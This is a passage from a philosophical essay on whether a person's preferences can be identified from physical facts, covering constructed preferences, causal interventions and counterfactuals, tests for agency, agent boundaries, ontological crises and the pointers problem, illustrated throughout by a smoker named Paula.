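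Psychologists have another reason to doubt that people carry a complete ranking in their heads. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic on constructed preferences, which people form when a choice requires them, drawing on their reasons and values. The anchoring experiment fits this view, because if a few irrelevant digits can change what someone will pay for chocolate, that person may never have had a fixed price. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions affects how people assess their own values.

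Such experiments don't prove that there was no prior preference, because a person might have a definite price in mind and an anchoring bias that distorts it. We can describe the same behaviour as a stable reward with a faulty planner or as a reward that changes with the circumstances. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) regards anchoring as formally very close to a taste. Someone may pay more for chocolate after seeing a high number, or because it tastes better. We count only the first effect as a bias, but we can't derive that distinction from the pattern of prices.

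Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing the single utility function with three stages. People evaluate their options in several ways, combine the evaluations as far as they can, and then decide. Paula might rate an evening's smoking high for pleasure and low for health. Combining the two ratings may let her rank her options in some circumstances but not in others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call cases without a ranking "preferential gaps" and distinguish them from indifference. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy while facing a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom.

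This model is more realistic than a utility function, but it makes the identification problem worse. An observer has to infer the person's evaluations, how they combine them and how they decide. If the assumptions about combining and deciding are flexible enough, any evaluations fit any behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone may not reveal the concepts people use to evaluate options. They suggest getting approximate versions of these concepts from language models, which have learned from text how people use words such as "helpful". This adds information from outside the person's behaviour, as normative assumptions do.

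The evidence on constructed preferences casts doubt on the idea of a single ranking that exists before every choice and covers all of them, but it doesn't show that people have no preferences. A ranking that Paula forms when someone offers her the pill is a physical state while it lasts, and it can cause her to accept. Instead of a single ranking, a physical account could identify the process that produces these short-lived rankings and the values it draws on.

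### Evidence that could decide the matter

If someone proved that every sensible account of a person is much longer than the degenerate ones, it would follow that we can't identify her preferences by choosing the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone can easily state this claim precisely, because formally defining "sensible" would already solve most of the problem of identifying preferences.

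Armstrong's scenarios suggest testing whether a learning system, given a few labelled examples of preferences, beliefs and biases, could sort new cases as people do. In his optimistic scenario, a few labels are enough for the system to make sense of psychology papers, novels and everything else people have written about what they want. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases share so much machinery in the brain that the system goes wrong as soon as it moves beyond the labelled examples. He gives the example of moral concerns about purity, which reuse part of the emotion of disgust.

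One commenter suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, since many biases affect the two differently. If Paula smokes but approves of abstaining, the difference could help show which of her evenings were lapses. We would still have to assume that her approval is less biased than her behaviour.

Success in such a test would show that people's judgments about preferences follow a learnable pattern, but not that this pattern is the only correct one. A machine trained on different labels might learn a different pattern equally well. Neuroscientists could provide stronger evidence by finding one part of the brain that rates outcomes and another that selects actions, and by showing that each can change without the other. They could then say whether the pill had altered Paula's ratings or her ability to act on them. If the brain has no such division, two people who agree on every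 physical fact about Paula may still disagree about whether she wants to smoke, but only because they use the word "want" differently.

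## Counterfactuals and the boundary of the agent

To show that Paula's ratings can change while her way of selecting actions stays the same, neuroscientists would have to change one and check whether the other changes. Observing both without intervening would not be enough. An action is one option among several, so a model in which Paula acts must also imply something about what would have happened if she had taken another option. Whether regularities in what did happen are enough for agency therefore depends on whether they also determine what would have happened.

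### Observing and intervening

Judea Pearl, whose causal models Ku uses, distinguishes observing that a variable has a certain value from setting it to that value. Suppose Tom, another smoker, drinks (X = 1) on half of his evenings, smokes (Y = 1) on half, and does both or neither on 90 per cent.

| | Smokes | Doesn't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Doesn't drink | 0.05 | 0.45 |

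When Tom drinks, he smokes with probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. Two different mechanisms would produce the same table. Drinking may make him want to smoke, in which case he drinks at random and his smoking matches his drinking nine times out of ten. Or smoking may make him thirsty, in which case he smokes at random and his drinking matches his smoking just as often.

Now suppose a friend makes sure that Tom has a drink. Pearl writes this intervention as do(X = 1). It replaces whatever normally determines X and leaves every other mechanism alone. If drinking causes smoking, Tom will smoke with probability 0.9. If smoking causes drinking, the probability stays at 0.5, because the friend has overridden the only link between the two. Observing more evenings without an intervention would not help us predict which probability is correct.

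Observing and intervening can even lead to opposite conclusions. In *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) describe a hypothetical disease to which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant. Of the patients who take a certain drug, 74 per cent survive, against 32 per cent of those who don't. But if everyone took it, only 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. It looks beneficial because doctors prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant patients have, so most of those who take it are resistant.

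### What a record leaves open

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps are normal. They work with Pearl's structural causal models, whose rules can also depend on background factors outside the model. Such a model answers three kinds of question:

- **Observation.** How often does Tom smoke on evenings when he drinks?
- **Intervention.** How often would he smoke if someone made him drink?
- **Counterfactuals.** He drank and smoked last night. Would he have smoked if he had not drunk?

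According to their Causal Hierarchy Theorem, in almost all structural causal models the answers at one level do not determine all the answers at the next. Here "almost all" means that a model picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. The gap does not depend on randomness inside the system. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) discusses a finite, deterministic version, in which two models produce the same history but different results under interventions.

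Experiments don't answer every counterfactual question either. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives an example that we can adapt to Tom. A coin toss decides whether he has company. On half of his evenings he is in a mood to smoke only in company, and on the other half only when alone. He therefore smokes on half of his evenings in company and half of his evenings alone, and a friend who varied the company would find no effect. The friend would get the same results if Tom ignored company and smoked at random half the time. But in the first case he would have done the opposite every evening if the coin had landed the other way, and in the second case he never would have. To tell these cases apart, we would need to detect his moods.

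Assumptions can narrow the gap. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) notes that standard methods can use observations to identify a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, up to "Markov equivalence", which means they find a group of graphs that imply the same statistical independences. Tom's two graphs, drinking → smoking and smoking → drinking, belong to the same group. Ibeling and Icard mention that observation is enough for a class of models in which all effects are linear and the background factors are independent and do not follow bell curves. But they prove that we cannot statistically verify any assumption that would generally let us infer counterfactual probabilities from experiments.

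A Humean can reply that these examples include only a few variables from a much larger world. The full mosaic includes the chemistry of alcohol, every other drinker and every nerve cell in Tom's head. The best summary of the whole pattern may fix the laws, and the laws may then settle what would have happened if Tom had not drunk. Bareinboim and colleagues agree that when scientists know the mechanisms, as in Newtonian physics, they can calculate the effects of an intervention.

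This reply works less well for worlds in which little happens. For example, a Game of Life world might contain only the alternating row of three cells. A neighbour-counting rule has to specify what happens to living and dead cells with 0 to 8 living neighbours, which makes 18 cases. Only six of them arise in this world, so either outcome is possible for each of the other 12, and 2¹² = 4,096 rules fit the world's complete history.

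One of those rules is simpler than Conway's. It makes a cell alive at the next step if and only if exactly three cells are alive now in the three-by-three block centred on it. A Humean should conclude that the simpler rule is the law. But the world could be a computer running Conway's program. A square of four living cells would then last forever, whereas under the simpler rule it would vanish in one step.

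Barry Loewer, a defender of Humean laws whom Ismael quotes, thinks it is a mere intuition that laws could differ while all events stayed the same. He thinks the best summary of what happens can serve every important scientific purpose of a law. Ismael answers that people use laws to choose between actions. They have to predict the results of every option, including those they will reject, so their beliefs about laws must go beyond any such summary. The simpler rule does make a prediction about the square, but it is still disputed whether anything in the world makes that prediction right or wrong.

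A physical model can avoid this dispute by including the update rule among its basic terms, as Oesterheld's does. We can then change some cells and calculate what follows. If the model contains only a history, its regularities determine what would have happened only to the extent that one rule summarises the history clearly better than the others.

The update rule still does not determine which cells to change. There are countless arrangements of particles in which Paula doesn't smoke tonight, and they lead to different outcomes the next morning. Lewis and Robert Stalnaker proposed considering the worlds closest to ours in which she doesn't smoke. Pearl's approach replaces the equation for smoking and keeps the others. Halpern and Piermont (2024) report in *Subjective Causality* that causal models without loops correspond precisely to a subclass of Lewis-style models. Either way, someone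 has to specify which worlds are close or which variables the equations contain, and neither the cells nor their update rule determines this.

### Options in a deterministic world

In a deterministic world, the exact state of the room before Paula lit her cigarette could have led to only one future. The philosopher Christian List argues that she could still have done otherwise, because agents and their options belong to a higher level of description than particles.

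A room with four possible physical states illustrates List's argument. In states 1 and 2, Paula is looking at a packet of cigarettes, and no psychological description distinguishes the two. State 1 always leads to state 3, in which she is smoking, and state 2 always leads to state 4, in which she is abstaining. The psychological state "looking at the packet" therefore has two possible successors, although each of the physical states 1 and 2 has only one. In List's view, both options are open to Paula because both are compatible with her situation as described at the level of agents. He denies that this openness is mere ignorance about particles, because he takes the psychological description to be the right one for explaining what people do.

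List's account fits Steiner's view that decisions appear only at a higher level. It also affects what an implementation map can look like. If the decision algorithm were deterministic, Ku's condition would rule out this map, because "looking at the packet" would need two different next states. To meet the condition, the algorithm would have to return several possible next states, or a probability for each.

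One could object that Paula was in fact in state 1, from which she was certain to smoke, so saying she "could have abstained" means only that a woman in a slightly different physical state would have. List's defenders can reply that claims about ability always leave out some details. When we say that a seated man can stand up, we don't mean that he will stand up given the exact state of his nerves.

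A coin in the air poses a more serious problem for anyone looking for agents. "Spinning in the air" is compatible with both heads and tails, so coarse-graining gives the coin open possibilities too. List counts possibilities as options only if they belong to an agent, a system whose behaviour we explain by its beliefs and goals, so we have to find the agents before we can find their options.

Helen Steward, by contrast, argues that agency itself is incompatible with determinism and that most if not all animals have agency, according to *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024). If she is right, no deterministic cellular world contains any agents, even if some of its structures play chess well.

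List and Steward disagree about what it takes for an option to be open. Physicists might discover whether the basic laws are deterministic, but that would not settle the disagreement. A theory of preference may not need to settle it either. We can ask how Paula would respond if cigarettes cost twice as much, and in a deterministic world with a known rule this question has an answer once we specify the change.

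### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent, because it would not change size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices.

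Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Its choice to go left or right is D, the square where it ends up is X, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The causal graph is simple:

D → X → U

The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intended with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

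pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Now suppose that experimenters change p or q and that the mouse learns of the change.

| p | q | Chance if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism variable" to the graph for each of the three original variables. These are the mouse's policy for D, the slipperiness p for X, and the position of the cheese q for U. Changing p alone changes the policy, and so does changing q alone, so the expanded graph has two new arrows:

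p → policy ← q

These arrows run against the order of events, since the slipping and the eating come after the choice. In a system without agents, such as one where X causes Y and Y causes Z, changing one mechanism would not change the others.

Two more experiments distinguish the mouse's decision from its goal. In the first, the mouse gets cheese with a fixed probability wherever it ends up, so it has no reason to adapt to the ice. This means its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. In the second, the experimenters move the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses, and it no longer has a reason to adapt to where the cheese is. It had been adapting because its choice affected where it ended up. Kenton and colleagues' procedure therefore labels the mouse's choice (D) a decision and the cheese it gets (U) a utility, and leaves its position (X) as an ordinary variable.

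The first of these experiments corrects a weakness of MEG, which can score Paula's visits to the shop as highly for the goal of having a packet in her bag as for the goal of smoking. If she knew that the packets no longer contained anything she could smoke, she would presumably stop buying them. Kenton and colleagues also object to Orseau and colleagues' method of comparing agents with devices, arguing that a single yes-or-no choice is too short to compress and that a method which considers only what a system actually does can mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent.

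We could learn more about why Paula takes the pill from similar experiments. If she still takes it when she knows it has no effect, she may want to please whoever is offering it. We could then offer her a pill that ends the craving, but arrange for her to smoke the same number of cigarettes whether or not she takes it. If she wants this pill but not one that does nothing, she cares about the craving itself and not only about her lungs.

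A mouse that hated cheese would choose the opposite direction in every row of the table but produce the same arrows. The graph therefore shows that the cheese matters to the mouse, but not whether the mouse wants it. Kenton and colleagues rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational agents by assuming that agents maximise their expected utility after every intervention. Someone who keeps smoking out of habit after learning that the cigarettes contain no nicotine might not want nicotine, or might want it and be slow to adapt.

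The agent also has to know about each change. Experimenters can tell Paula what they have done, while a mouse may have to learn from repeated trials. A system that doesn't adapt may simply be uninformed, so we need to know what it believes about causes and effects. Halpern and Piermont show how to infer such beliefs from preferences between interventions. Suppose Paula cares about the craving but is indifferent between taking the pill and taking it while someone else also removes the craving. She must think the pill will remove the craving anyway. If her preferences satisfy certain axioms, Halpern and Piermont can represent them with a causal model, probabilities and a utility function. But their method starts from her preferences, so in a physical account we could use it only after finding some of those preferences another way.

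Whether a system adapts can also depend on how much of its history we include. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will switch the cooler on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The training process would adapt to a new environment, but the finished policy generally would not.

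*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* takes the opposite approach, ignoring how a system came about and looking only for beliefs in its internal states. Even a machine with no outputs can then count as acting, although its "actions" affect only the imaginary world of the interpretation. Such a machine would fail Kenton and colleagues' test because its actions have no real effects to change.

### Where the agent ends

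Oesterheld sums over all structures, which avoids drawing a boundary between Paula and her armchair. But we need a boundary to say which part of the world has a given preference.

One proposal defines the agent's boundary by statistical independence. A Markov blanket is a set of variables separating an inside from an outside, such that once we know the blanket's state, we can learn nothing more about the outside by observing the inside. The term comes from Pearl's work on statistical models, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have used it to describe the boundaries of living things. An animal's blanket would consist of the sensory states through which the world affects it and the active states through which it affects the world. This definition requires only probabilities, so it contains no hidden value terms.

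Markov blankets are too common to distinguish agents from other things. If we surround any region of a Game of Life grid with a wall two cells thick, no cell inside the wall touches a cell outside it, and no cell in the wall touches both sides. If the cells' starting states are random and independent, the inside and the outside are independent of each other given the full history of the wall. The wall is therefore a Markov blanket, even if the region inside is empty. This follows because cells affect only their neighbours, and the same reasoning suggests that Paula and her armchair together also have a Markov blanket.

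A fixed set of variables also cannot mark the boundary of a glider or a person for long, because a glider consists of different cells after every few steps, and Paula exchanges matter with her surroundings as she breathes, eats and sheds skin. Critics such as the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg object more generally that a Markov blanket is a feature of a statistical model, and that treating it as a real boundary in the world requires further argument. Statistical independence may help us list possible boundaries, but we need another criterion to choose between them, such as whether the system inside adapts.

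The test for adaptation cannot always separate agents either. Kenton and colleagues discuss a person and a robot that share a utility. The robot learns what the person wants by watching her decisions. Their procedure attributes all the decisions to a single agent. They hope a later version will distinguish agents with a common goal.

The choice of variables also affects what counts as a decision and what counts as a goal. Kenton and colleagues consider a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, and if the readings are left out instead, the goal is to produce that kind of thermometer.

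*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that agency in general depends on the observer's choices. In the paper's definition, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. The paper argues that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice the observer makes, and it calls the four choices together a reference frame.

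- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person wielding a stick. Depending on what she is doing, the stick may be part of her or part of her surroundings.
- **Source of action.** A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, while a wall does not seem to be the source of its fall when a wrecking ball hits it. But in some cases one set of causal variables reveals an agent and another set doesn't.
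- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. We need some principle to dismiss this goal as meaningless.
- **Adaptation.** A system that follows a fixed rule adapts if any change in its output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument, without a formal proof or a precise definition of a frame. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples don't establish this, because two frames can disagree even if one is better. Dennett would choose the frame that lets us predict the most. Abel and colleagues mention his approach as one possible principle for choosing a frame, but say it is unclear which principles are defensible.

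Velocity also depends on a reference frame, but this doesn't make motion arbitrary, because physicists can calculate from one observer's measurements what another will measure. The thermometer example suggests that something similar may be possible for agency. The graph with all three variables explains why each smaller graph gives the answer it does, and Kenton and colleagues see no contradiction between them. A general method for translating between frames would make agency's dependence on the frame a minor problem. Abel and colleagues would have a much stronger case if two equally detailed frames gave conflicting answers about a system's agency and no fuller description explained the conflict.

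Where we draw the boundary matters most for Paula's craving, though the physical facts are the same wherever we draw it. If we draw it around her whole brain, the craving is part of her, and she satisfies one of her own desires when she smokes. If we draw it around only the processes that weigh up her options, the craving is part of her surroundings, like the price of cigarettes, and she gives in to outside pressure when she smokes.

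Experiments could give us a physical reason to prefer one of these boundaries. Suppose Paula learns that tonight's cigarettes contain no nicotine. If her craving fades, it is adapting to what smoking would achieve, which is a reason to include it in the agent. If it stays just as strong whatever she learns, it is more like the thermostat that keeps switching on the cooler. The craving might also respond to news about nicotine but not to news about her lungs. Both boundaries would then contain a system that adapts, and we could say what Paula prefers only relative to a choice of boundary.

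## What the objects of preference are in physical terms

Paula's preferences concern cigarettes, her health and her craving. Wherever we draw her boundary, a physical model has variables only for particles or cells, not for these things. A coarse-graining can group together all the physical states in which she is smoking a cigarette. But many coarse-grainings classify every cigarette she has ever smoked the same way and differ on whether a herbal cigarette, or a device that heats tobacco without burning it, counts as a cigarette. To specify her preference, we have to say which grouping it is about.

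Paula has no list of particle arrangements in mind, and she may never have thought about the new device. People also wanted tobacco for centuries before physicists developed quantum theory, and their desire still had an object under the new physics.

### Carrying a goal into a better model

An artificial agent's goal might no longer apply to anything after the agent changes its model of its environment. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" for such a model. For example, suppose an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined, its utility function has nothing to apply to.

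One way to avoid the crisis is to define utility over the agent's own observations, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent usually care about the world rather than the agent's inputs. Paula also cares about more than her own sensations. If she wanted only to feel that she was breathing easily, a drug that hid her breathlessness would satisfy her as well as healthy lungs would.

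De Blanc's alternative is to translate the goal. He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent then observes something that depends on the new state. A map φ takes each state s of the new model and returns a probability for each state t of the old one. The new utility of s is the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

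U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) × U₀(t)

De Blanc chooses φ together with a map ψ from the old model back to the new one. We can then predict the result of an action directly in the new model, or translate the state into the old model with φ, predict the result there, and translate it back with ψ. The two predictions should be as close as possible, and so should the corresponding predictions starting from the old model. The two models should also lead the agent to expect the same observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and looks for the maps with the smallest total. Ku's condition on implementation maps also compares two routes, but requires them to agree exactly.

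In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table gives the best map that de Blanc's program found. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing on the second square from the left.

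| Square in new model | Counterpart in old model | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over perfectly, because the agent can see when it is at the right end. The other goal carries over imprecisely. The agent would give square 3 half the utility of square 2, although nothing in its old goal implied that any square half satisfied it.

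The method uses only the agent's possible actions, its observations and which states follow which, without labels such as "right end". De Blanc describes it as ad hoc and too slow for large models. His search also got stuck on several inferior maps, and he reports the best of ten runs. The method applies only to finite models with the same actions and observations, and he leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors or if the models divide time differently.

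### Wanting things that may not exist

The two models can belong to different agents. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, considers an AI that tries to serve a person whose model of the world differs from its own. The person's values depend on latent variables, which a model includes but nobody observes directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are latent variables, since only light, sound and the like reach us.

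Wentworth thinks people care about high-level things such as trees, and did so before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so the inputs to their values are not complete physical states. He also thinks they care about how things actually are, not just about their own estimates. Someone who wants her children to be happy does not want to be fooled into thinking that they are. Wentworth finds these two claims hard to reconcile, because if her children's happiness is a variable that exists only in her model, it is unclear what its actual value could be.

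His example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, though ghosts don't exist. She doesn't merely want to believe that they are happy. The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in someone's model, and to say what "correspond" means.

De Blanc's method would not help her. Suppose her old model includes a ghost who is happy or sad at each step with equal probability, and whose mood affects nothing she can observe. If a map translates some state of the new model as "happy ghost", swapping "happy" and "sad" throughout the map gives another map with exactly the same score, so we could not tell from the score which states she should hope for.

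Paula's behaviour may not reveal what she values either, even if we know she is perfectly rational. Suppose her utility is a sum of separate terms for her lungs, her sister's happiness and the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai. When she decides whether to smoke tonight, her choice affects only the term for her lungs, so she doesn't need to evaluate the others. An observer would learn nothing from her choice about how much she cares about the stranger. It would help to know what she would do if she could affect the stranger's life. People sometimes pay for results they will never see. Wentworth imagines someone paying to have her name engraved on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If the engraver left her name off, she would not get what she wanted, though she might never find out.

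Many latent variables are less troublesome than ghosts because they correspond to patterns in the physical world. Wentworth points out that "tree" refers to a pattern found in many places on Earth. Even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. The same is true of cigarettes, which look, burn and taste much alike.

Depression, the main example in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021), falls somewhere between trees, which exist, and ghosts, which don't. We talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes a person's symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. A model linking every pair of five symptoms needs ten links, while a model with one hidden cause needs only five. The simpler model may be useful even if the hidden cause doesn't exist. Paula's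 craving could likewise be a convenient name for restlessness, irritability and thoughts of cigarettes that reinforce one another.

Demski doubts that we should always look for the best translation between two models, because even the best one may be bad. He suggests asking instead whose estimates the person would trust. Paula might believe that a psychiatrist with a Nobel Prize for work on depression can judge how depressed she is better than she can. The psychiatrist's estimates would then count because Paula believes they are accurate. This approach doesn't require a shared model, but we can apply it only if we already know what Paula believes and what those beliefs are about.

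Demski also gives a harder version of the ghost example, in which someone's whole morality rests on pleasing the ghosts of her ancestors and she learns that there are none. She might keep her values and drop the explanation. She might drop every value she had explained by ghosts, such as honesty, and keep the rest, such as dancing. Or she might try to work out which values she would have had anyway. We could perhaps predict which she would do, but she might not trust her own reaction, and Demski thinks she would need philosophical help.

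In a review of Wentworth's essay, Kosoy argues that the problem comes partly from treating people as having one fixed model, when they are always learning. In her proposal, an agent starts with a loose model of the things it cares about, which leaves much of their behaviour unspecified. Every detailed hypothesis it considers comes with an interpretation map ι from detailed states to states of the loose model. If r is the reward function on the loose model, the reward of a detailed state s is r(ι(s)).

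This is de Blanc's translation with the map built in from the start. The agent never faces a crisis, because it considers only hypotheses that come with a map. But its loose model can never change, so it has to allow from the beginning that there may be no ghosts. To describe Paula physically, we would still have to find her loose model and explain what makes a given map the right one.

### Preferences over propositions

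Oesterheld's utility functions assign a number to every complete history of a cellular world. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski calls this kind of view "reductive utility". It assumes that each possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, that a rational agent's preferences are a utility function on such worlds, and that a program can compute that function to any desired accuracy. If someone cares about beauty, their utility function must contain a procedure for detecting beauty in an arrangement of particles, and Paula's would have to contain a procedure for detecting cigarettes.

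Demski prefers an approach developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which preferences attach to propositions, such as "I smoke tonight". An agent gives each proposition a probability and a desirability, which is roughly how welcome the news would be that the proposition is true. If X and Y can't both be true, the desirability of "X or Y" is a weighted average:

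des(X or Y) = [P(X) × des(X) + P(Y) × des(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

Suppose Paula thinks there is a 0.2 chance that she will smoke tonight and cough tomorrow, which has a desirability of −4, and a 0.6 chance that she will smoke and not cough, which has a desirability of 2. The desirability of smoking is then

(0.2 × −4 + 0.6 × 2) / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5

If abstaining has a desirability of −2, Paula prefers to smoke. We can divide "smokes and doesn't cough" further, for instance into smoking in company (probability 0.3, desirability 3) and smoking alone (probability 0.3, desirability 1), which again average 2. The Jeffrey-Bolker axioms assume that we can always divide a proposition further, so we never reach a complete world. Paula can also start from the desirability of "smokes" without working out the details, provided that her judgments are consistent.

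There is a new ambiguity in inferring Paula's beliefs and desires from her ranking of propositions, because different sets of numbers for those beliefs and desires can give the same ranking.

| Proposition | Probability | Desirability | Rival probability | Rival desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes and coughs | 0.2 | −4 | 0.1 | −8 |
| Smokes and doesn't cough | 0.6 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.6 |
| Abstains | 0.2 | −2 | 0.15 | −2.67 |
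| Smokes | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

In the rival columns, Paula thinks that smoking followed by a cough is half as likely but twice as bad. Both sets of numbers obey the averaging formula and give the same ranking of all seven propositions we can build from the first three rows. Finer propositions don't remove the ambiguity as long as there is a limit either to how good or to how bad things can get. We would need evidence other than her ranking, such as what she would bet or what goes on in her brain, to find out how likely Paula thinks the cough is. Commenters on Demski's essay disagreed about whether they notice their own beliefs and values as separate when they make decisions.

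Another commenter was suspicious of the approach because it seems to build in evidential decision theory. The formula uses ordinary conditional probabilities, which can differ from the probabilities that would result from an intervention. In Bareinboim and colleagues' drug example, giving the drug to everyone would lower survival. But suppose a patient knows only how often people who do and don't take the drug survive. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, "I take the drug" has a desirability of 0.74 for her, and "I don't" has 0.32. Taking the drug is good news because it suggests that she is resistant. Demski replied that James Joyce, a leading defender of causal decision theory, also works with Jeffrey and Bolker's framework. A causal theorist can use it to represent what an agent welcomes and add a separate rule for choosing actions.

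### The button that nobody may ever press

Demski argues against computable utility functions with the example of a button. Pressing it on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can describe a world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day someone presses the button and 0 on every other day. A program that reads the string can return 10 when it reaches a 1. But if every digit is 0, it will read forever, because no finite number of zeros proves that a 1 will never come. This simple preference is therefore not a computable function of worlds.

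An agent that evaluates propositions can still handle this case. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. After n days without pressing, the probability that it ever will is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). At the start, its prospects are worth 0. After three days, the probability is 1/9, so its prospects are worth 10 × 1/9 − 10 × 8/9, or about −7.8. The agent can calculate all this without knowing how the string continues, and can see that it should press the button now.

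Kosoy, reviewing Demski's essay, doubts that the method works so well in general. Suppose someone picks a program at random, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after n steps. We can compute the probability that the button goes down on any given day. But the probability that it ever goes down is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts. No algorithm can compute it, so the agent can't evaluate the proposition. Kosoy also questions whether we need uncomputable preferences at all, since researchers don't yet fully understand the computable ones.

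Her main objection concerns the objects of preference. She agrees that we shouldn't define a person's utility over quarks, but thinks the Jeffrey-Bolker framework offers only a hint of a solution. A full solution would specify the language in which an agent constructs its propositions and how observations change their desirability, and prove that agents of this kind do well. She also thinks we can solve the problem without giving up utility functions, for example with infra-Bayesian physicalism, though she acknowledges that her theory has drawbacks.

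In reply to an earlier version of these criticisms, Demski said he wants to allow as many coherent preferences as possible, to avoid ruling out any that people have. Someone might want beautiful things to exist whether or not anyone sees them, and it is unclear which physical or even macroscopic objects that preference is about. People also switch between different ways of describing the world. An economist may think only of individuals and their utilities, while a hippie talks about good and bad energy. Demski thinks combining the values in these two pictures would take philosophical work that might never end. Kosoy answered that we should not expect any mathematical theory of ideal agents to reconcile economists with hippies. She thinks people's preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, and that we should learn how they change by observation.

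Demski later conceded that he had set up a false dichotomy by bundling together separate choices: whether to define beliefs on propositions, whether to define utility on propositions, and whether to allow uncomputable utilities. He still holds that the Jeffrey-Bolker framework is more general, because a probability distribution and a utility function on worlds can be converted into probabilities and desirabilities for propositions.

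This generality matters less in a physical account of Paula than in a theory of how she should reason. She may never think about complete worlds, but the physical model contains complete histories. If "I smoke tonight" is true in some of those histories and false in others, it corresponds to a set of them, and we still have to find out which set. The averaging formula does not determine which set, because it only constrains how Paula's attitudes to her propositions should fit together. It would work equally well if "I smoke tonight" meant that it was raining in Lima.

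### Building reference from sensations

Ku tries to specify which set of histories a thought picks out. According to the abstract of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, sense data refer to their own occurrence, and all other content consists of logical and causal combinations of sense data. A brain state that occurs whenever Paula smells smoke means, at the simplest level, that this very sensation is occurring. More complex content combines sensations, as in "this smell and that taste", and then refers to their causes, as in "the cause of this smell and that taste".

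In Ku's view, thoughts about external things have to be "earned". We may say that Paula is thinking about the cause of a smell only if this explains how her brain works better than saying that she is thinking about the smell. Suppose that she sees a lit cigarette and expects to smell smoke. If a cold then blocks her nose, she stops expecting to smell it but still expects it to hurt her lungs. This makes sense if she has a model in which one object causes all these effects, but would be strange if she had merely learned that certain sensations go together.

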